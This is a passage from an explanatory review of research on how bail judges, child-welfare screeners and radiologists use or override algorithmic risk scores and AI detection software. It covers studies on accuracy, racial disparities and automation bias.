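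3. Repeat the exercise for only those defendants who score below a given cut-off, and then for other cut-offs. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court followed the score at any chosen level of strictness.

Each judge can then be compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If releasing the 80 people with the lowest scores would have led to only 11 such cases, the judge's departures from the ranking did harm. Holding the release rate fixed avoids penalizing judges merely for being stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but the extension is usually short because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

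A randomised trial offers a different solution. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers chose at random the cases in which the judge would see a score, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the results. The choice there was between cash bail and a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. Let q be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and let r be the share who received one and did stay out of trouble. Then

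share given cash bail needlessly = q − r

Nobody knows q, but random assignment makes it the same, apart from chance, whether or not the judge sees the score, so it cancels out in a comparison of the two groups. If r is 60% with the score and 58% without it, showing judges the score has spared two defendants in every hundred a needless cash bail.

That works for comparing judges with and without the score. But the trial left no cases to the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only the best and worst results consistent with the data when they compared judges against the score alone. Albright avoided the problem by studying judges' decisions, not what defendants did afterwards, so the Kentucky results can show whether advice changes decisions but not whether it improves them.

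### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

The data from the mid-Atlantic city cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. They still paid attention to the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its advice changed from release to detention.

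Compared with following the algorithm at the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct among the people released by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error about 6 points) and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release (standard error 14 points). Both figures describe the judges as a group, because the data on a single judge are usually too noisy to classify that judge with confidence. They kept the 90% figure in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

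Even when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A different goal, such as preventing violent crime rather than missed court dates, therefore does not seem to explain their results. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

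The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To study what set such judges apart, Angelova and colleagues formed a stronger group from all judges whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This generous threshold may well have let in some judges who were no better than the algorithm, but the group as a whole had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm.

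The stronger judges overrode the score about as often as the others, so no one could have identified them from override rates alone. Both groups also used the information behind the score in much the same way. Years of experience, gender and political affiliation made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the stronger group, but former police officers were less likely to be in it.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information outside the score. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports mentioned aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while the stronger judges more often used conditions such as drug treatment or staying away from a victim.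 Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

Weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic events. In the four shifts after they handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not measurably decrease.

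### Changing the advice without changing the score

The judges in that city always received a score and a recommendation together, so we cannot tell from their decisions what the recommendation added. Kentucky provides a cleaner test. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Officers calculated the score the same way as before. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

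The recommendation for leniency covered about 90% of cases, although judges had previously been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that to match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, but it did so for all scores below 14. The score ranks defendants but can't determine how many should be released, so the cut-off was a political choice.

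Judges responded by releasing more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The share rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Albright then compared defendants with almost the same score on either side of the 14-point cut-off. Even before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above, partly because the officer described them as "moderate" and not "high" risk. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation therefore seems to have raised the chance of a lenient decision by 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

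The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which complicates this estimate. Albright estimates that they had already been doing so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30 to 40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases. In another check, lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a tool to see that these people were low-risk.

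The judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation changed their decisions without telling them anything new about the defendant. Albright attributes this to reduced exposure to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges may also have complied because they respected the statute or because it was slightly easier than giving a reason.

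Albright uses race only as a control, so the Kentucky study does not establish whether the recommendation widened or narrowed racial gaps. Some evidence comes from Virginia, where courts use a risk tool in sentencing. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a study there by Stevenson and Doleac found that departures from the tool's advice tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

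The trial in Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that uses people's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the three scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled.

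Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not. Showing it to them therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

The recommendations did not measurably improve the judges' accuracy. Judges who saw them imposed needless cash bail about as often as judges who didn't, and released people who then got into trouble about as often too. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found for when to show a recommendation was to show it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, which would have prevented about one mistake in every hundred cases.

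Letting the tool decide alone would have made things worse, because it would have imposed needless cash bail on more people than the judges did, particularly among non-white defendants. The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge would. It was also harsher than the judges, and less accurate. This is a weak test of language models, since Llama 3 had no training for the task and is well behind the models of late 2026.

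### Why the two studies disagree

In one place, most judges would have made better decisions by following the algorithm, but in the other, following it would have led to worse decisions. The findings differ partly because the studies compared different things.

| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, Wisconsin |
| Choice | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
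| Misconduct | Missing court or a new arrest, taken together | Missing court, new crime and new violent crime, taken separately |
| Tool advised the stricter option | About 16% of cases | About 36% of cases |
| Stricter outcome under the judges | About 17% of cases | About 25% of cases |
| Strictness of the tool when tested alone | Adjusted to match each judge | Left as designed |

The last three rows matter most. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail much more often than judges imposed it, so on its own it was bound to impose cash bail needlessly in many cases. It might still have ranked defendants by risk better than the judges did. Angelova and colleagues tested only the ranking, by matching the algorithm's release rate to each judge's. A tool can do well on that test and badly on the Dane County one just because someone set its cut-off for cash bail too low.

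The judges may also have differed. Skill varied widely among the city's 62 judges, and a county whose judges resembled the best of them would gain little from a simple score. We also can't tell from the city's data whether the score helped or hurt its judges, because they had it in every case. Even the weak ones may have done better with it than they would have without it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in an influential simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a more advanced algorithm could have cut pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Those gains depend on courts following the algorithm, and the effects in real courts have been much smaller. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have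 had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

They also see no sign that judges rely too much on the tools, and in Virginia the advice became less influential over time. This is reassuring about automation bias, at least for judges, who often override the tools. But their review does not cover Albright's study, which found an increase of 15 percentage points in lenient decisions, an effect that is hard to call modest. The Kentucky recommendation came from the legislature and protected judges from blame when a lenient decision turned out badly. Advice to detain offers no such protection to a judge who was already inclined to detain, so a tool's effect may depend on who makes the recommendation and what it is, as well as on how well the tool predicts.

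### What counts as a correct decision

In all the research on accuracy, detaining someone counts as correct if they would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, and releasing someone counts as correct if they do neither. But judges have to decide on probabilities. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court or being arrested again. A judge who detains them all is right in about 30 cases and wrong in about 70, even though the grounds were equally good in every case. Whether a 30% risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted is a question about the value of liberty, which can't be answered with outcome data.

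In Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis, whether the judges clearly did better than the tool depends on how bad one considers a needless cash bail compared with the outcome bail is meant to prevent. For missed court dates, the judges clearly did better if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. For violent crime, the ratio only had to be 0.35. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as a needless cash bail would use a ratio of 0.1, at which neither clearly did better. The tool did not clearly do better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

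In the mid-Atlantic city, too, better prediction makes two policies possible but doesn't determine which is right. The city could follow the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates and prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year, which Angelova and colleagues value at $2.8 million. Or it could release everyone, which would free about 1,950 more people a year, a gain of about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The misconduct rate among released defendants would fall slightly, from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%, but because more people would be free, the number of incidents would rise from roughly 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants.

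The outcome measures have limits too. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on how many police officers patrol the area, and many crimes never appear in the records. A single category of misconduct groups someone who forgot a court date with someone who attacked a witness. The measures also don't record whether the judge listened to the defendant before deciding.

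## Child-welfare screeners who received faulty scores

American child-welfare agencies handle about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). They can't visit every family, so screeners decide, often within minutes, whether to open an investigation. A visit can be intrusive and traumatic, but without one a child may remain in danger. Where the agency provides a risk score, the screener is an advised decision-maker, like a judge setting bail. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made some of these scores wrong, which let researchers see how screeners responded to them.

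### From the phone call to the decision

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse, whatever the score. The county can choose whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. These made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), which the county's Department of Human Services commissioned from researchers at Stanford.

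*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff handle such a report. The screener gathers the details, looks up the family in the county's records and assesses the danger to the child, then runs the tool, which displays a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). A supervisor reads the whole report, including the score, and makes the final decision. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) adds that the investigator who then visits the home does not see the score.

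The first version of the tool, which ran until November 2018, had two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if it did not. The models used records of earlier child-welfare reports, criminal cases, behavioural health treatment and public benefits. The screener saw the highest score that either model produced for any child in the report.

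If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory". The label was misleading, because supervisors could still decline to investigate if they recorded their reasons, and they did so for 21% of the labelled children in Cheng and colleagues' data. The label still made the supervisor's job more like a gatekeeper's, because the default was to investigate and only a decision not to needed an explanation.

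### What screeners did with the wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the tool's first 17 months. During that time, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. These errors created an experiment that nobody could ethically have run on purpose. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high.

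De-Arteaga and colleagues compared each displayed score with one recalculated later from corrected inputs. Screeners investigated families with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether that score was correct, which they would not have done if they had simply followed the tool.

| What the screener saw | Recalculated result | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
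| Score of 11 to 15 | Equal or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label not justified | 57% |

Screeners investigated about the same share of families who should have had the label whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. They did pay attention to the tool, though. After its introduction, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for families who qualified for the label rose from 58% to 71%.

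The investigation results suggest that screeners had good reason to depart from the low scores. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were much less successful with scores that were too high. Their catch rate for unjustified labels was 43%, so they still investigated most families with one, and between 11 and 15 an inflated score made no clear difference to their decisions. They set aside 34% of all labels, a higher share than in Cheng and colleagues' data, which cover a longer period. Unless at least about 40% of labels were unjustified, most of those overrides were of correct labels. Overriding a correct label may still have been reasonable, because the label means only that the family's records resemble those of families whose children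 later entered foster care, and the latest call may describe nothing worth investigating.

Access to other information probably helped the screeners most. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the original county records, which were still correct, so they could make a good decision without noticing a fault in the score. A screener who read about several earlier reports and judged the child to be in danger would investigate without realising that the tool had counted none of them. The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might equally have led screeners to skip the records.

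The recalculated scores are an imperfect benchmark. Some differed from the displayed scores because the records had changed since the call, for instance about who the suspected abuser was. If an investigation added damaging information, the original score would look too low in hindsight, making the screeners seem more successful than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that such changes affected the scores less than the software fault did.

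### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

Cheng and colleagues asked whether screeners made the tool's decisions more or less equal between Black and white children. They compared what staff did from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 20 percentage points under the tool alone and 9 points under staff using it. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* after the county supplied corrected data.

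| Share investigated (corrected data) | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff using the tool clearly produced a smaller gap than the tool alone would have, but the gap was hardly smaller than when they worked without it. The comparison with the tool alone has the same weakness as the one in Dane County, because the hypothetical policy is stricter than the staff were. In the original data, however, the tool alone produced a larger gap than staff did at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

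The corrected data did not support the finding on accuracy. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. On that measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can be called more accurate.

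Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn how staff made their adjustments. Most of what they saw was ordinary casework. One family scored 20 after many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services, but the screener saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Another report alleged that a mother had withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. It received a low-risk score, but the screener wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and there had been a similar one before.

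Many staff also believed that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they could pay for private therapists. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public services, so discounting that contact narrows the racial gap. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did think about race, mainly because they suspected that people report Black families more readily. Staff also discussed uncertain cases with colleagues in the same room. These accounts are plausible, but staff gave them three to five years after the decisions, when the county was using a newer version of the tool, and after seeing figures on the racial gap.

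Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-alone policy is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. They compared almost 80,000 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. The racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points from 10.9. It fell most, by 6 points, among the highest-scoring reports, where the default is usually to investigate. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. Two of the three authors helped to build the tool, which is a reason for some caution.

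On this evidence, part of the improvement came from restricting staff's discretion, whereas Cheng and colleagues credit staff for using it. Both can be right, because staff may have corrected for the tool's excesses in most cases while the default made them treat the highest-scoring families more alike. The default may have worked in much the same way as the recommendation to Kentucky's bail judges.

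### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies could randomize access to the score. Grimon and Mills did this with a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, in a trial covering 4,681 children. The tool gave a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of foster care within two years, but no recommendation. Teams of about five people heard the full allegation and then reached a unanimous decision. In between, they could look up the score for a random half of households.

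Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. They found no clear change in foster care or in new reports to the agency. The evidence of benefit is encouraging but not conclusive, and it comes from a research programme led by the designers of these tools.

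Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also suffered less harm afterwards when the team had the score.

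Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it summarised the family's history, so the team could focus on what had changed. The teams' notes give this some support. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior". The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

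The law did not allow a trial of the tool alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it might have performed under assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the score still did slightly better than the tool alone under realistic assumptions, though the difference was within the margin of error. Following the score strictly would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children. An earlier draft reported a highly significant narrowing of gaps in harm between social groups, but that result came from a software error. The February 2026 version still reports a narrowing, but its estimate is also consistent with no narrowing.

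### Criticism and the county's replies

Critics doubt that people can correct a tool built on the agency's own past decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that agencies watch some families too closely and make arbitrary decisions about them, and that these biases become part of tools such as Allegheny's. The score predicts foster care, which depends on officials' decisions as well as parents' behavior. If officials were too quick to remove children from poor families in the past, the model will rate similar families as high-risk, and later removals may appear to confirm its predictions.

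The county disputed the claim about poverty, stating in a reply that Cheng and colleagues quote that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. A supervisor pointed out that other records associated with poverty, such as public mental health treatment, could still raise the score. The county dropped benefits data from the second version of the tool in November 2018.

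Screeners' discretion has critics too. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Screeners accounted for up to 19% of that gap. Erin Dalton of Allegheny's human services department conceded to StateScoop, a news site, that the county's data contain biases, but argued that the tools help staff make less biased decisions than they would on gut feeling alone. The before-and-after figures give her argument some support, but they don't support the stronger claim that the tool itself is unbiased.

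A pending lawsuit may test who answers for these decisions. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit alleging that the Allegheny agency took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people, but NCCPR expects the tool to be, in effect, on trial too. The federal government seems interested in wider use. FREOPP, a think tank, cites a 2026 issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families on how such models could improve child safety.

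### Conditions that helped

Access to independent information is the best-supported explanation for why staff could check the scores. In Allegheny, staff could open correct records when the score was based on wrong ones. In Colorado, the designers left the current allegation out of the model, so the team always had important information that the tool lacked. Such information isn't enough by itself, since many bail judges also had it and used it badly. Knowing what the score left out may have helped Colorado's staff.

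Their training gave examples of this. A clear allegation of sexual abuse must be investigated whatever the score, even if the child has no history. A child with a long history should not get an investigation if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Allegheny's screeners had a different kind of preparation, having learned the job before the tool existed and become used to working from the raw records.

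Staff may also have needed time to use what they knew. About a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, and the benefit appeared mainly in those. The longer discussions may not have caused the better decisions, because harder cases take longer and may also gain more from a score.

Finally, Colorado's teams could freely disregard the score, and in Allegheny a supervisor could disagree with even a "mandatory" label. Making disagreement harder is harmful when the label is wrong, although Rittenhouse and colleagues' results suggest that a default can also restrain biased screeners.

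No study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Experience may be the hardest to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data ending in December 2017, when many screeners could still remember working without a score, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners did not learn what happened to the families they screened, so newer staff can't easily make up for this lack of experience by learning from their mistakes.

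## Radiologists who read scans with AI

A radiologist usually has less information to check the software against than a child-welfare screener, who can compare a risk score with what the caller said on the phone. The software has analysed the same scan the radiologist is about to read, so although the patient's history and earlier scans help, the radiologist has to do most of the checking by examining the image. Radiologists still write the report and can disregard the software, so they are advised decision-makers. The timing of the advice matters a great deal, because a mark already on the scan can steer how they read it.

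### What the radiologist sees, and when

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. To find one, a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images of the chest for dark gaps in blood vessels that a dye has made bright. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes the software that one large American hospital system uses for this. The software analyses each scan as it joins the queue. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and shows a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious spot. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey label.

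For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived when the scan was already open, so in practice they were a second opinion partway through the reading. The typical radiologist also moved the cursor over the highlighted image for only about a third of alerts.

Some breast-screening programmes hide the AI's result from radiologists during the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one example, the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) this way. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

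*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found that radiologists reading mammograms looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast when they could see the AI's output. They also detected cancer more accurately. This shift in attention is less helpful when the cancer is outside the area the software marked.

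### Wrong suggestions in an experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

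| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). At these average rates, an inexperienced radiologist would have rated about 25 of the 40 test cases correctly and a very experienced one 28 or 29, compared with 28 for accepting every suggestion.

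The table's two columns refer to different mammograms, so they don't show accuracy on the same scans falling from about 80% to 20%. Some of the 12 cases may have been harder, and Dratsch and colleagues report no readings without suggestions to compare against. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggested category that was too high.

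These percentages don't measure how often radiologists in a clinic follow bad advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than real systems make, and that no patient depended on the readings. It is hard to say which way these conditions distort the result. Radiologists might be more careful with a real patient, but they might also be less alert to rare errors, as the research on rare targets suggests.

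Bad advice from people may mislead physicians as much as bad advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Cancers the software fails to mark

Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a wrong answer, but screening software can also err by failing to flag a cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of error with a real product. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases in which it had raised a false alarm.

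On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. This is better evidence of harm than the earlier experiment, because the same people read the same scans with and without AI. They also fixed their eyes on points in these images slightly less often when the AI was on.

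More surprisingly, specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly clear, rose from 21% to 39% on the cases that the AI had wrongly marked. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that experienced readers are suitably sceptical of the AI's marks. But everyone read without AI first, and readers flagged fewer cases in both groups the second time, so a general shift between the two rounds could explain part of both results. It probably doesn't fully explain them, because the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong.

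Less experienced readers seem more vulnerable to false alarms from AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans with a false AI mark, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

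These studies are small and their test sets are full of errors, but they suggest that experience protects readers better against a false mark than against a missing one. That would make sense, because a reader can examine a marked spot and reject it, but to catch a missed cancer the reader has to keep searching after the software has found nothing.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer alerts

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied the ordinary work of 389 radiologists at eight sites, using 117,063 scans for lung clots from 2012 to 2024. The sites introduced the AI software between August 2019 and July 2022. Almost half of the scans predate it, and the comparisons between radiologists and the AI use 53,880 scans.

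The average radiologist agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. Radiologists at first rejected nearly 30% of flagged clots, but by the second year this had fallen to about 12%, where it roughly stayed. They continued to diagnose clots in 2 to 3% of the scans the software called clear.

There are several possible reasons for the fall:

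- Radiologists may have learned from what happened to patients that the alerts were usually right.
- They may have become more deferential and checked the alerts less carefully.
- Hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert leaves a record of the mistake, so agreeing may feel safer, much as following the recommendation may have felt safer to Kentucky's judges.
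- The software may have improved. The developer did integrate it better with the queue and the image viewer, but its core functionality stayed the same, so a much better algorithm is a less likely explanation. Easier access to the heat map could still have persuaded radiologists to accept more correct alerts.

The mix of hospitals also changed, because five of the eight sites joined after the first year had begun. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't distinguish learning from deference or hospital pressure, because they don't know which rejected alerts were correct.

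A fall in the override rate doesn't show whether radiologists have become better at judging alerts. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts for clots are false. Radiologists who reject 30 of the 100 must be dismissing at least 20 real clots. If they later reject only 12, they may have improved greatly, rejecting all ten false alarms and just two real clots. But they may instead be rejecting 12 real clots and accepting every false alarm.

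Repeat scans give some evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Among patients scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected an alert, both the radiologist and the AI found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%. These percentages appear to describe only about 26 patients. Doctors may have ordered repeat scans for the patients they were most worried about, and a clot can form or disappear between scans, so the second result doesn't settle who was right about the first scan.

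Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected alerts. In the fifth year, the most sceptical 5% rejected about half of their alerts or more, while the median radiologist rejected none. That zero may partly reflect small numbers rather than complete deference. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and would have received perhaps seven alerts a year, so could easily have rejected none by chance. Years of experience made no clear difference. Women rejected 11.6% of alerts and men 18.0%, but this difference doesn't show who was more accurate.

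Engagement with the alerts isn't a simple sign of good checking either. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the highlighted images agreed with 91% of alerts, while those who did so for 8% and those who did so for 45% both agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the alerts and the 45% group was examining them critically.

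Each radiologist read an average of 10.4 of these scans per month, up from 5.3, but the average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis stayed near 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see this as a possible gain in productivity and describe mortality as roughly unchanged. One-year mortality was stable, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients. The later period included the pandemic and a larger share of emergency cases, so this rise isn't evidence that the software caused harm, but it does mean the mortality figures can't show that the faster work was safe. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate causal effects from the staggered introduction of the software and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

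### Who was right when they disagreed

Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, ran software from the company Aidoc on 32,501 lung-clot scans over about 18 months. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8% of them. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey) explains that the team extracted each radiologist's finding from the written report and compared it with the AI's. Expert radiologists then reviewed every scan on which the two differed, and their verdict counted as the correct answer.

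The experts sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of disagreements and with the AI in 11.3%.

| Type of disagreement | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist reported none | about 170 | about 145 (85.6%) | about 25 |
| Radiologist reported a clot, AI flagged none | about 540 | about 485 (89.8%) | about 55 |

According to the experts, the radiologists corrected about 630 of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode it about 80 times. The experts did not re-examine scans on which the radiologist and the AI had agreed, so nobody knows how many errors the two shared. Shared errors would add equally to the totals for the AI alone and for the radiologist with AI, so if the experts were right, the radiologists clearly improved on the AI's output.

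The catch rate remains unknown, however, because nobody counted the shared errors. The reported sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists who had seen the AI's result may therefore be too high, since it leaves out any clot that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

The experts were also radiologists and may have shared some of their colleagues' habits. When the team presented its results at a conference in December 2024, the AI was right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the published figure. That percentage therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the team adjudicated and counted the cases.

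Northwell's figures also can't show whether the AI made its radiologists better, since they had its output throughout. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* ran an AI on the earlier scans of 3,316 patients and compared the output with the reports that radiologists had written. Of 717 patients with a clot, the radiologists had missed 60 and the AI missed 23. By comparison, Northwell's radiologists missed about 25 of more than 3,000 known clots. This suggests that they benefited from the AI, although the patients and hospitals were different.

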